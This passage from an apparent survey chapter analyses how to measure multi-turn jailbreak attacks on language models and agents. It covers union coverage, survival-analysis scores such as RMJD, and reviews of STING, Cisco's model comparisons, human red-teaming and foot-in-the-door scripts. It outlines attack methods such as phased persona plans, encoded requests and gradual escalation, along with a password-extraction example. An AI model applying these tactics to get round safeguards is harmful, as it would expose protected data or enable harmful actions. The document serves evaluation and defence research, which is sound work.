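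A message can also combine two tactics, such as a claim of authority and an invented deadline. The testers in the human study chose the dominant tactic in such cases, which keeps the totals simple but hides the combination. Recording every tactic would be more informative, but the totals by tactic would then add up to more than the number of jailbreaks. In the count of strategies tried, the combined message should count once because it belongs to one plan.

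Rewording is the easiest case to settle. If the visitor repeats her worksheet story more politely, she has made another attempt with the same strategy. The new wording may succeed where the old one failed, so it counts as another message or attempt. Counting it as another strategy would let an attacker raise the strategy count just by swapping synonyms.

### Do more variants reach more behaviours?

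Nobody has to settle every question of definition to see whether a new variant is useful. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose a measure called union coverage, the share of behaviours that at least one variant breaks:

union coverage = |S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ| ÷ N

Here Sᵢ is the set of behaviours broken by the i-th variant, and N is the number of behaviours tested. Suppose there are ten behaviours. Variant A breaks numbers 1 to 6, B breaks 1 to 5, and C breaks only 7 and 8. Adding B to A leaves the coverage at 60%, while adding C raises it to 80%, even though C has the lowest success rate of the three.

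Maple and colleagues tested the measure on PAIR, an attack in which one model repeatedly rewrites a prompt after reading the target's replies. They gave the attacker three templates, based on role-play, logical argument and appeals to authority, and tried each on 100 HarmBench behaviours. With three rounds of rewriting, the templates succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of the behaviours against Mistral 7B, and at least one template succeeded on 88%. Against the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, the best template succeeded on 75% and at least one succeeded on 93%. The researchers conclude that the templates complement each other.

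The gain from using three templates may come partly or wholly from repeated attempts. An attacker model words its messages differently each time, so running the same template again may also break new behaviours. Maple and colleagues did not compare the three templates with three runs of one. On Mistral, three runs of the authority template would have covered 69% of behaviours if every run broke the same ones, and 97% if each run had an independent 69% chance on every behaviour (1 − 0.31³). The three templates together covered 88%, which is between these figures, so the result does not show how much changing the template added.

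Another of their experiments makes the luck explanation more plausible. Bijection learning is an attack that teaches the target a code through worked examples and then makes the request in that code. In six of the 36 settings, the code left all 26 letters of the alphabet unchanged, and the settings differed only in the number of examples. On Qwen3-0.6B, each of these six broke between 33% and 52% of behaviours. Together they broke 83%, 31 points more than the best of them, though few people would call them six strategies.

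Union coverage therefore needs a control with the same number of runs. If ten plans cover 80% of behaviours and ten runs of the best plan cover 78%, the extra plans have added almost nothing. If ten runs of the best plan cover only 50%, the other plans have reached behaviours that it did not.

The measure is also useful for comparing whole groups of attackers. Li, Han and colleagues combined six automated attacks and counted a behaviour as broken if any of them succeeded. Human testers still had a success rate 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher on three defended models. Up to three testers could try each behaviour, and it counted as broken if any of them succeeded.

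### What a report must state

In their survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, recorded attack results together with the target model, the judge, the attacker's access and the number of attempts allowed, where the studies gave them. They avoided comparing numbers when differences in procedure meant that two studies had measured different things. Turn and strategy counts need more detail still:

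- The turn limit for each conversation, and any limit on the total number of messages. The human testers had 30 minutes each and no turn limit, so nobody can compare their counts directly with those of an attack that stops at ten turns.
- The number of resets allowed, and whether turns from abandoned conversations count.
- Whether the attacker can backtrack, whether deleted exchanges count, and whether the attacker remembers them.
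- What the attacker can observe and change. An attacker that sees a judge's score after every reply has an advantage over one that sees only the reply. The human testers could not see the model's output probabilities or edit its earlier answers, but they could choose between three settings for how random its replies were.
- The success rule, including the judge, the score required, and whether the count stops at the first success or the last message.
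- The definition of a strategy, who or what wrote the strategies, and how many the attacker could try.
- Whether averages include failed attacks.

Under these headings, the museum visitor succeeded with her second strategy, on her seventh message. She used one restart and one backtrack, saw only the chatbot's replies, and had no limit on turns. The chatbot's history contained two earlier exchanges when she succeeded, and an attack counted as successful if the password appeared anywhere in a reply.

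## How do the counts become a measure of difficulty?

The museum visitor got the password with her second strategy. A full test gives such a number for each behaviour where the attack succeeds, but not for those where it fails. Medical researchers have the same problem when they follow patients for five years and some are still alive at the end. They use survival analysis, a family of statistical methods for analysing the time until an event, which can include the patients who are still alive. Talokar and colleagues apply these methods to jailbreaks, treating the first success as the event and the number of strategies tried as the time.

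### Survival, discovery and hazard

Let S be the position of the first strategy that jailbreaks the target on a particular behaviour. For the museum visitor, S = 2. If the attacker stops after five failed strategies, we know only that S is greater than 5. Statisticians call such an observation *censored*.

Two functions describe how S varies across a test set:

Sur(s) = Pr(S > s)

Dis(s) = Pr(S ≤ s) = 1 − Sur(s)

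The survival function, Sur(s), is the share of behaviours still unbroken after s strategies. The discovery function, Dis(s), is the share broken within s strategies. Plotting Dis(s) against s gives the *discovery curve*, and its height at the end of the budget is the ASR.

The *hazard* is the chance that the next strategy works on a behaviour that has resisted all the earlier ones:

h(s) = Pr(S = s | S ≥ s)

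Suppose an attacker tries up to five strategies on each of ten behaviours. The first strategy jailbreaks Model A on four behaviours, and the second does so on two more. The first two strategies fail on Model B, but the third, fourth and fifth each jailbreak it on two more behaviours. Both models have an attack success rate (ASR) of 60%.

| Strategy | A: newly broken | A: hazard | A: discovery | B: newly broken | B: hazard | B: discovery |
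|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4/10 | 0.4 | 0 | 0/10 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2/6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0/10 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0/4 | 0.6 | 2 | 2/10 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0/4 | 0.6 | 2 | 2/8 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0/4 | 0.6 | 2 | 2/6 | 0.6 |

Model A's hazard falls from 40% to zero because the early strategies succeed on the easiest behaviours, which leaves only the hard ones for later strategies. The model doesn't get better at resisting during the attack, since each strategy starts a new conversation and the model has no memory of the earlier ones.

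### Why an average over successes misleads

The simplest summary is the average of S over the successful attacks, which is 1.3 for A and 4 for B. This ranks the two models sensibly, but the average can also fall when a model becomes safer, which makes the model look easier to break. Suppose B's developers fix the weaknesses that the fourth and fifth strategies exploited. The attack then succeeds on two behaviours instead of six, both at the third strategy, so the average falls from 4 to 3.

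The same thing can happen with turns. *PsychJail* (2026), which trains an attacker model to use persuasion, reports a mean successful turn between 1.20 and 1.37 for its four targets. For Gemma 2 9B, the mean was 1.24, but the attack had not succeeded on 18.8% of the 543 prompts after three turns. Counting every failure as the full five turns raises the mean to about 1.9. Even that underestimates the turns a jailbreak would take, because the failures are censored.

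### The area under the discovery curve

Talokar and colleagues' score, Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery or RMJD, adds up the heights of the discovery curve as far as the budget, S_max:

RMJD(S_max) = Dis(1) + Dis(2) + … + Dis(S_max)

For model A this is 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.8, and for model B it is 0 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2. A higher score means that jailbreaks come earlier or more often. With five strategies, the score is 5 if every behaviour is jailbroken with the first strategy and 0 if none is ever jailbroken.

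The score is also an average over behaviours. A behaviour that falls to the first of five strategies contributes 5, one that falls to the second contributes 4, and so on down to 1 for the fifth. Behaviours that never fall contribute 0. If m is the average position of the first success, counting only behaviours that fell, then

RMJD = ASR × (S_max + 1 − m)

For model B, this is 0.6 × (6 − 4) = 1.2. After the developers' repairs, it falls to 0.2 × (6 − 3) = 0.6. Multiplying by ASR corrects the misleading average, so the score improves along with the model.

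RMJD can also be used to calculate cost per success, the measure used for the TRACE defence. The mean number of strategies used per behaviour is S_max − RMJD + ASR, which is 4.4 for model B. Dividing this mean by the ASR gives 7.3 strategies per success for model B, compared with 4.7 for model A.

But very different models can have the same RMJD. A model scores 1.0 if the first strategy elicits two of the ten behaviours and no strategy elicits the other eight. A model also scores 1.0 if the first four strategies elicit none of the behaviours and the fifth elicits all ten. An attacker with five strategies can elicit all ten behaviours from the second model but only two from the first, so RMJD should be reported with the ASR.

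### When attacks stop early

In the ten-behaviour example, every attack either succeeds or uses all five strategies, so Dis(s) is a simple fraction. In real tests, an attack can stop before either happens. Suppose the service hosting model B fails, and the tester has to abandon two unbroken behaviours after the third strategy. Attacks on six others succeed at the same points as before. Counting the abandoned behaviours as resisted gives an ASR of 60%, and leaving them out gives 75%.

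The Kaplan–Meier estimate, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, uses each behaviour for as long as it stays in the test. At each strategy k, let n_k be the number of behaviours still under attack and d_k the number that fall. The estimated survival is the product of the shares that hold out at each step:

Sur(s) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − d_s/n_s)

The first two strategies elicit none of the ten behaviours. The third elicits two, and the tester abandons two more, leaving six. The fourth elicits two of those six, and the fifth elicits two of the remaining four. Survival after five strategies is therefore 8/10 × 4/6 × 2/4 = 0.27, and discovery is 73%.

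The method assumes that the abandoned behaviours would have been broken at the same rate as those still in the test. If the tester dropped them because they were hard to break, the estimate would be too high. If the tester drops nothing early, the product reduces to the simple fraction, as in model B's original results, where 8/10 × 6/8 × 4/6 = 4/10.

A success rate measured on ten behaviours is very uncertain. With the confidence interval formula that Talokar and colleagues use, a 60% rate would have a 95% interval from 33% to 88%.

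### STING

Talokar and colleagues developed these measures for STING, their automated attack on agents. Each attack uses language models in four roles. A strategist invents a harmless-looking persona and divides the harmful goal into phases. An attacker plays the persona and works through the phases in conversation with the target. After each reply, a refusal detector checks for an open or disguised refusal. If it finds none, a phase-completion checker decides whether the target has done what the current phase requires. The attacker receives the verdict and the reason for it, then either moves on or tries the phase again.

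If the museum chatbot could also handle files and email, the phases might be to find the treasure-hunt file, copy out the password and send it to the visitor. Promising to send the password would not complete the last phase.

The tests used 176 prompts from AgentHarm, covering its 44 public behaviours in four wordings each. The wordings differ in how detailed they are and whether they hint at which tools to use. The attacker could try up to ten strategies per prompt, with up to ten turns per strategy, and stopped at the first success.

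The researchers also used AgentHarm's own score, which runs from 0 to 100. It depends partly on whether the agent used the right tools in the right order with suitable inputs, so partly completed tasks earn credit. The table shows English results. Except for Qwen3-Next's, the single-prompt scores are calculated from the published percentage increases.

| Target | Score, single prompt | Score, STING | ASR, STING |
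|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35 | 73 | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 31 | 62 | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46 | 51 | 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 24 | 34 | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 | 32 | 29% |

STING roughly doubled the single-prompt score for Qwen3-Next, DeepSeek and Claude. The gain was only 11% for Gemini, which had complied with single prompts the most. Against Qwen3-Next, five strategies worked nearly as well as ten, scoring 67.8 compared with 72.7. X-Teaming, which was built for chatbots, scored only 27.0 against the same model with five strategies and access to the same tools, which was lower than the single-prompt score.

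RMJD ranks the agents in the same order as the success rates in the table, with Qwen3-Next the easiest to jailbreak and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the hardest. The order is the same at every number of strategies. Talokar and colleagues proposed RMJD for models with similar final success rates, but these five range from 29% to 85%. With ten strategies, RMJD cannot exceed ten times the ASR, so Claude could score at most 2.9 however early its jailbreaks came, while Qwen3-Next could reach 8.5.

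The 176 prompts also provide less information than 176 unrelated prompts would, because a model that refuses one wording of a behaviour will often refuse the other three. The published margins of error are nevertheless about as wide as they would be for unrelated prompts. If all four wordings of a behaviour always had the same result, the true margins would be twice as wide.

Human annotators checked the judges on samples in Urdu and Telugu. The completion checker made no false acceptances in 56 samples, but the refusal detector found only 71% of the refusals in its 83 samples. A missed refusal shouldn't cause a false jailbreak to be recorded, because the completion checker must still accept the reply. But it gives the attacker the wrong feedback, so the attacker may need more turns.

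### Comparing languages with a Cox model

STING attacked Qwen3-Next, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash in seven languages, using the same English plans each time. A discovery curve for each language would mix the effect of the language with the difficulty of the behaviours, some of which are far easier to obtain than others. The researchers therefore compared languages within each behaviour, using a version of a model that the statistician David Cox published in 1972:

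h_H(s | x) = h⁰_H(s) × exp(βx)

Here H is a behaviour, x marks the language, and h⁰_H(s) is the baseline hazard for that behaviour in English. The baseline can change in any way from one strategy to the next. Statisticians call the model *stratified* because each behaviour has its own baseline. The factor exp(β) is the hazard ratio. If it is 1.5 for Urdu, a strategy that has a 10% chance of working in English has a 15% chance in Urdu on the same behaviour.

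The model can estimate the hazard ratio without knowing the baselines. Suppose a behaviour has resisted two strategies in both languages, and the third strategy succeeds in only one of them. With a hazard ratio of 1.5, the chance that it succeeded in Urdu is 1.5 ÷ (1.5 + 1), or 60%, however difficult the behaviour is. The fitting procedure finds the ratio that makes the observed order of jailbreaks most likely. Behaviours that are never jailbroken in any language don't affect the estimate.

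The 95% intervals for the hazard ratios, compared with English, were as follows. Those in bold exclude 1, which would mean no difference.

| Language | Qwen3-Next | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.76–1.20 | 0.73–1.38 | 0.84–1.29 |
| French | 0.95–1.44 | 0.84–1.53 | **1.04–1.64** |
| Ukrainian | 0.73–1.16 | 0.83–1.65 | **1.11–1.79** |
| Hindi | **0.62–0.98** | 0.98–1.95 | 0.94–1.58 |
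| Urdu | 0.80–1.35 | 0.79–1.47 | **1.18–2.08** |
| Telugu | **0.44–0.74** | 0.87–1.69 | 0.72–1.37 |

The agents here were not generally easier to jailbreak in languages with little training text, unlike the chatbots in earlier studies. Urdu and Telugu have the least training text of the seven languages, but Gemini was easier to jailbreak in Urdu and Qwen3-Next was harder to jailbreak in Telugu. With 18 comparisons, about one interval would exclude 1 by chance alone, so the borderline results for Hindi and French deserve little weight.

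Timing can reveal a difference in difficulty that final success rates barely show. Qwen3-Next's final success rates were close, at 80% in Telugu and 85% in English, but the hazard per strategy was 26% to 56% lower in Telugu, so most of the same jailbreaks happened later. The transcripts suggest that caution caused little of this delay. In Telugu and Hindi, the agent often called the right tools, which earned a high AgentHarm score, but the results did not fulfil the request. The strategy count rises whether a model refuses or fails at the task, but only refusal is a sign of robust safety training.

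An attacker can also switch languages. When a prompt counted as jailbroken if the attack succeeded in any of the seven languages, GPT-5.1's jailbreak rate was 77%, compared with 53% in its weakest single language. As with union coverage, part of that increase may come simply from the extra attempts.

### Reasoning and defences

Talokar and colleagues give hazard ratios only for languages. They report the effects of reasoning and defences as changes in score or success rate, so it is unclear whether reasoning and defences prevented jailbreaks or only delayed them.

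Letting the target reason before it answered generally made it safer. In Telugu, attacks succeeded 74.4% of the time against the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next and 80.2% against the ordinary version. In English, the AgentHarm score fell from 72.8 to 65.2 with reasoning, but the attack success rate rose slightly, from 85.2% to 87.5%. For GPT-5.1, with five strategies, the English success rate was 44.4% without reasoning, 37.4% with medium effort and 44.2% with high effort. Medium effort was also safest in Ukrainian and Telugu. Each of these rates has a margin of error of about seven points, so the advantage of medium over high effort could be due to chance.

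The researchers tried two simple defences on Qwen3-Next. Prompt Guard, a small classifier that checks each user message and blocks those it classifies as malicious, lowered the harmful-task score in English by 3.8%. It probably caught so few because STING's messages are meant to look harmless one at a time. A short standing instruction to refuse when the whole conversation reveals a harmful plan lowered the harmful-task score by 38.9% and the score on harmless tasks by 5.7%. The instruction worked about as well on Gemini (41.1%) but much worse on GPT-5.1 (13.8%). The researchers left out Llama Guard, which can read the whole conversation, because it rejected 47.2% of harmless prompts in an initial trial.

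### Turns, order and budget

RMJD counts strategies and uses turns only as a limit. Suppose two strategies fail against one agent after two turns each, and a third succeeds in four. Against another agent, the first two strategies fail after ten turns each, and the third again succeeds in four. The attacker used 8 turns against the first agent and 24 against the second, but S is 3 for both. The turn limit also affects whether a strategy has enough turns to succeed, so an RMJD measured with five turns per strategy is not comparable with one measured with ten.

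Survival analysis works equally well with turns as the unit of time. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), which trains image-and-text models to stay safe in conversation, treats the first turn with a low safety score as the event and censors conversations that remain safe for ten turns. The trained models' survival curves stay above those of the untrained versions. For an attack like STING, researchers could count turns across all the conversations about one behaviour, up to a maximum of 100.

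Another problem is that the order in which the attacker tries its strategies can change RMJD a great deal, though it doesn't affect the ASR if each strategy starts afresh and the attacker tries all of them on every unbroken behaviour. Suppose each of the six behaviours broken in model B is vulnerable to only one strategy. If the attacker tries the five strategies in reverse, discovery becomes 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, and RMJD doubles from 1.2 to 2.4, even though the model and the strategies are the same.

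In STING, the strategist writes its plans in advance, so the order reflects little more than the order in which the strategist happened to list them. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), a study of attacks that try many random variations of one prompt, uses an estimate that doesn't depend on order. It can be adapted to strategies. The attacker tries all G strategies on a behaviour, without stopping at the first success, and counts the number that work, H. The chance that N strategies chosen at random would all fail is

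Sur(N) = C(G − H, N) ÷ C(G, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With one working strategy out of five, survival falls by a fifth at each step, and model B's RMJD comes to 1.8, halfway between the two orders. The disadvantage is cost, because the attacker can no longer stop early. The method also suits only attackers that do not learn from one strategy to the next. A person who chooses a third approach because of what went wrong with the second has an order that means something, and shuffling it would describe a less skilled attacker.

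The budget also affects the score and can reverse a ranking. Suppose the attacker continues to ten strategies, eliciting no more behaviours from model A but the last four from model B at the sixth strategy. RMJD is then 5.8 for A and 6.2 for B, although A looked much weaker after five strategies.

Dividing the score by the budget does not make scores from different budgets comparable. If the X-Teaming averages give the position of the first success, the formula above puts both GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 0.89 of their maximum, even though successful attacks took nearly three times as many strategies against Claude. The attacker had 50 strategies against Claude and 10 against GPT-4o, and three extra strategies hardly reduce the area when the budget is 50. A fair comparison would cut both curves off at ten strategies. Publishing the whole discovery curve lets readers do this for any budget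 up to the one used.

### Models that abandon correct answers

Researchers have also used survival analysis to study how long a model stands by a correct answer under pressure. *Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) tested nine models on 700 questions in 39 subjects. It kept the conversations that began with a correct answer, and challenged the model up to eight times in each. Some challenges asked whether the model was sure, while others claimed expertise, insulted it or pretended that it had agreed to a wrong answer. The event was the first wrong answer, and conversations that stayed correct for all eight turns were censored. The data cover 36,951 turns.

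Large changes in meaning from one user message to the next predicted a much higher hazard of early failure, with a hazard ratio of about 4.7 for GPT-4o. The challenges came from eight fixed templates, so this may partly reflect the content of particular templates. For example, a message that suggests a wrong answer could be more likely to cause a failure than one that expresses doubt, regardless of how much either differs in meaning from the previous message.

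The total change in meaning over the conversation seemed to protect the model, lengthening the time to failure by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6. Li and colleagues suggest that models adapt to a shifting conversation. But the total grows with every turn, so if it stops growing at the first wrong answer, lasting longer will itself raise the total. The researchers also describe the quarter of conversations with the highest totals as high-risk, with a median survival of 4.2 turns, which is hard to reconcile with a protective effect.

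The researchers then used the survival estimates to warn of failures. For a conversation that is still correct at turn t, the chance of a wrong answer within the next two turns is 1 − Sur(t + 2) ÷ Sur(t), and the system gives a warning when this chance passes a threshold. In 140 test conversations, it gave a warning before the failure in 76% of those that failed, typically two turns ahead, and a false warning in 19% of those that stayed correct. The researchers ran it on finished conversations, so they did not test whether a warning could have prevented a failure.

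Li and colleagues' results also suggest caution about the hazard ratios for jailbreaks. A Cox model assumes that a condition multiplies the hazard by the same factor at every step, but they found that the effect of sudden changes in meaning varied over the conversation. Models that stretch or shrink the time to failure, instead of multiplying the hazard, predicted failures more accurately, with an average error score of about 0.18 compared with 0.34 for the Cox model. That gap is suspiciously large. Predicting a 50% chance for every conversation would score 0.25, so the Cox model's predictions were less accurate than that, even though it ranked the conversations well. One of the alternative models also had an error of zero at the last turn, which suggests a problem with the scoring there.

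A language could likewise help a jailbreaker with the first strategy and make no difference afterwards, and a single hazard ratio would hide this. Another difficulty is that the Cox model treats time as continuous, whereas many jailbreaks in a test like STING happen at exactly the same strategy number. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a model designed for separate steps. It studies when agents make a claim that ends an episode of up to 20 steps, and estimates the hazard with

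log(h(t) ÷ (1 − h(t))) = α_t + βx

The term α_t gives every step its own baseline, so ties are not a problem. A jailbreak study could use the same equation with strategies as the steps and add a term that lets the effect of a language or defence vary by strategy.

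## Do models that resist single prompts also resist conversations?

Models that resist single prompts often don't resist conversations. A model can refuse almost every harmful request in a single message and still comply in a quarter of multi-turn attacks, while a few models show the opposite pattern. It is harder to tell how much of the difference the conversation itself causes, because most comparisons also change the attacker or the subject.

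### Human testers against defended models

Early evidence came from the 2024 study in which Li, Han and colleagues had professional testers attack four defended versions of Llama 3 8B. The developers of such defences had reported success rates below 10% for automated attacks that fit in one message. The testers, who had no turn limit, reached success rates above 70% on HarmBench. One of the defences was CYGNET, which alters the model's internal activity to keep it from producing harmful text. Its developers had reported a 0% success rate for every automated attack, but the testers broke it on 70.4% of the 240 behaviours.

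When a behaviour went to a second or third tester, that person started without knowing anything about the earlier attempts. A reviewer checked each apparent success, and GPT-4o made a final check of those that passed.

Successful attempts took 12.6 to 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence, and defences with lower attack success rates did not consistently take longer to break. These times exclude behaviours that no tester elicited, and the 30-minute limit also kept the averages low.

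The 537 conversations that Li and colleagues published also include successes against unlearning, a defence in which developers try to erase hazardous knowledge from a model instead of training it to refuse. The testers had no time limit on the 43 biology questions used to test this defence, and spent 240 hours on them in total. Their success rate was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. They found these questions harder than the HarmBench behaviours, perhaps partly because few of them had studied biology.

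Li and colleagues compared people who could hold a conversation with programs whose attacks had to fit in one message, so their results can't separate the effect of human attackers from the effect of multiple turns. About 92% of the testers' successful HarmBench attacks used more than one turn, but the testers had no reason to limit themselves to one, so we don't know how many attacks could have succeeded in a single message. Li and colleagues suggest a follow-up that would limit the testers to one turn.

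The study is better evidence that a ranking of defences can change with the type of attack. CYGNET resisted automated attacks better than RR, a related defence, but the human testers broke CYGNET more often.

### Cisco's comparison of 15 models

In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI with single prompts and conversations. They work for Cisco, which sells security products for AI systems and so benefits if its customers conclude that models cannot resist attacks on their own. In a blog post about the results, Cisco argues that protection has to move outside the model, and names its own product.

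Each model received the same 2,006 single prompts, for a total of 30,090 across all models. The multi-turn test had 1,456 conversations, in which the attacker could adapt to the target's replies. The researchers tested the models without the system prompts and content filters that a finished product might add. The table gives the attack success rates. Some of the single-prompt rates and changes were calculated from the other published figures.

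| Target | Single prompts | Multi-turn | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
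| Claude 4.5 and 4.6 (five models) | 2.19–3.64% | 11.16–16.20% | about +9 to +14 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

The remaining two models, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano, had multi-turn rates of 12.18% and 12.61%, about half that of the full GPT-5.4.

On single prompts, GPT-5.4 looks as safe as the Claude models, but in conversation the attacks succeeded against it about 1.5 to 2 times as often as against them. Amazon's three Nova models were much harder to jailbreak in conversation than with single prompts. Nova 2 Lite went from one of the weakest models on single prompts to the strongest of the 15 in conversation.

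A fair comparison would pursue the same goals in both formats, but Conley and Chang never state that theirs did. The subjects they list suggest that the goals differed. Hate speech, profanity and specialised advice had the highest success rates among the single prompts, while the leading categories in the conversations included murder and the exploitation of people and forests. Success rates depended heavily on the subject. Across all models, the multi-turn success rate was 3.70% for bomb threats and 61.33% for murder, a difference larger than any model's change between the two formats.

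The gap therefore combines the effects of the conversation and the subject. Even the Nova reversal could come from the subjects, if those models readily write profanity but usually refuse requests about violence. The researchers also chose some single prompts because these had worked well before, so the single-prompt rates depend on how many such prompts they included.

The multi-turn rates also use an odd unit: they are shares of 6,986 "attacks", about 4.8 per conversation. Each attack is one adaptive attempt, but it is unclear how the attempts relate to the conversation around them. If several attempts belong to one conversation in the ordinary sense, Nova 2 Lite's 7.89% could mean that anywhere from about 8% to 38% of conversations contained a success. The share would be about 8% if the successes were concentrated in as few conversations as possible, and about 38% if each was in a different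 conversation.

This also affects the margins of error. With around 466 attacks per model, the margin for GPT-5.4's multi-turn rate is about four percentage points if every attack is independent, but nearly nine if all the attacks in a conversation succeed or fail together. GPT-5.4's 22-point rise is too large to be chance in either case, but the differences among the Claude models could easily be due to chance.

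#### Reasoning in Grok

The two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast make a cleaner comparison because they were given the same test and differed only in whether reasoning was on. Turning it on cut the multi-turn rate roughly in half, by 44.83 points, but cut the single-prompt rate by only 10.17 points. Single-prompt tests alone would have shown a much smaller benefit.

The result may not hold for other models. When Talokar and colleagues tested their attack on agents, they found that reasoning slightly raised its success rate against Qwen3-Next in English.

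#### Strategy families

Conley and Chang sorted their multi-turn attacks into five strategy families: role-play, misdirection through ambiguous context, reframing after a refusal, splitting a task into parts, and gradual escalation. Averaged over all models, role-play succeeded most often (29.89%) and gradual escalation least often (20.04%). Success rates varied much more between models than between families. Within each family, the rates for the most and least vulnerable models differed by 79.51 to 89.25 percentage points.

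The researchers conclude that developers should publish a separate success rate for each family, because an overall rate can hide a particular weakness. That may be good advice, but the large differences between models don't support it. Overall multi-turn rates differ by 80.41 points between Grok without reasoning and Nova 2 Lite, so these two models would differ by about 80 points within each family even if each were equally vulnerable to all five.

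Breaking results down by family would be more useful for a model that resists four families and fails against the fifth than for Grok without reasoning, which had high jailbreak rates for all five. Conley and Chang report noticeable variation between families for some of the stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A developer of these models could use the breakdown to decide which families to concentrate on.

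#### Open-weight models

Cisco had earlier tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*. Multi-turn attacks succeeded 2 to 10 times as often as single prompts, with a success rate as high as 92.78% against Mistral Large-2. In the study of closed models, most models fit this pattern but the three Nova models contradict it, although Cisco presents the study as confirming the pattern.

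Ratios like these also exaggerate the change in models that start from a low rate. GPT-5.4's rate rose ninefold and Gemini 3 Pro's only fourfold, but Gemini had the larger absolute increase. If attackers switched from single prompts to conversations, about 220 more of every thousand attacks would succeed against GPT-5.4 and about 550 more against Gemini.

Press coverage can make it unclear what was tested. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco researchers obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. The full headline adds that success rates reached 88%. That figure matches the rate for Grok without reasoning in the May study, which covered a wide range of subjects, so it is probably not a success rate for questions about biological weapons.

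### The same message with and without its conversation

Researchers can separate the effect of the conversation from that of the request by sending the same final message twice, once at the end of a conversation and once alone. In *Automating Deception*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025) did this with 1,500 scenarios based on the foot-in-the-door effect, 1,000 about illegal activities and 500 about offensive content. They used GPT-5 to generate the topics, then fitted them into fixed sequences of five messages that begin with harmless questions and end with the harmful request.

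The target model received all five messages in order and replied to each in the multi-turn condition, but received only the fifth message in the single-turn condition. The attacker could not reword a message, retry after a refusal or choose a new strategy, so extra attempts cannot explain the difference between the conditions.

| Target | Illegal activities: alone | Illegal activities: with conversation | Offensive content: alone | Offensive content: with conversation |
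|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.7% | 33.5% | 88.0% | 97.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 59.4% | 73.8% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5 | 28.9% | 43.9% | 78.8% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 11.6% | 24.1% | 78.8% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 11.8% | 14.4% | 71.2% | 80.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

For requests about illegal activities, the conversation raised the jailbreak success rate of all five OpenAI models by 2.6 to 32.8 percentage points. GPT-4o Mini complied with almost none of the final messages when they were sent alone, but with a third of them when they followed the conversation. The final message gave the same professional reason for asking in both conditions, so the increase came from the four exchanges before it.

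The effect was less consistent for offensive content. The conversation raised the success rate for three of the OpenAI models and lowered it for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Mini, perhaps because the earlier messages made the purpose of the last one more obvious. Kumarappan and Mujoo similarly found, while designing the scenarios, that more frequent mentions of the sensitive topic led to more refusals.

Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku resisted nearly all the attacks in both conditions. But the attacks followed fixed scripts, and an attacker who adapts to the replies might do better. Conley and Chang's adaptive attacks succeeded 73.35% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, a later Gemini model, though the subjects and the judging also differed.

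Kumarappan and Mujoo propose a defence called pretext stripping, in which a safety system checks the latest message again without the conversation before it. Their figures for GPT-4o Mini show why this could work for illegal activities. It would do little for offensive content, where most of the OpenAI models complied with more than 70% of the final messages even without the earlier conversation.

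Pretext stripping also fails when the last message is harmless by itself. The museum visitor's last request, for help with a blank on a worksheet, would pass this check, because only the earlier exchanges reveal that the missing word is the password. The experiment likewise can only test final messages that make sense alone, so it leaves out the attacks that depend most on the conversation.

*Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) compares whole attacks instead of final messages, presenting each attack as both a single prompt and a conversation. On average, the conversations succeeded 24.1% of the time and the single prompts 21.0%, a much smaller difference than Cisco found for most models.

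Different attacks succeeded in each format, even though the averages were similar. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only as conversations, so a developer who tested with single prompts alone would have missed them. Another 8.3% worked only as single prompts. On GPT-3.5, every attack that worked as a conversation also worked as a single prompt, and a third of the successful attacks worked only as single prompts. These percentages are all multiples of a twelfth, so each may be based on as few as a dozen successes.

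### How strong is the single prompt?

The size of the gap also depends on how hard the single-prompt attacker tries. Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing AI systems, ran a quick test of GPT-5.2 on the day of its release (*GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment*, 2025). Attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline, 61.0% with single-turn jailbreak techniques and 78.5% with multi-turn ones. The multi-turn rate was therefore about 18 times the baseline rate, but less than a third higher than the single-turn jailbreak rate.

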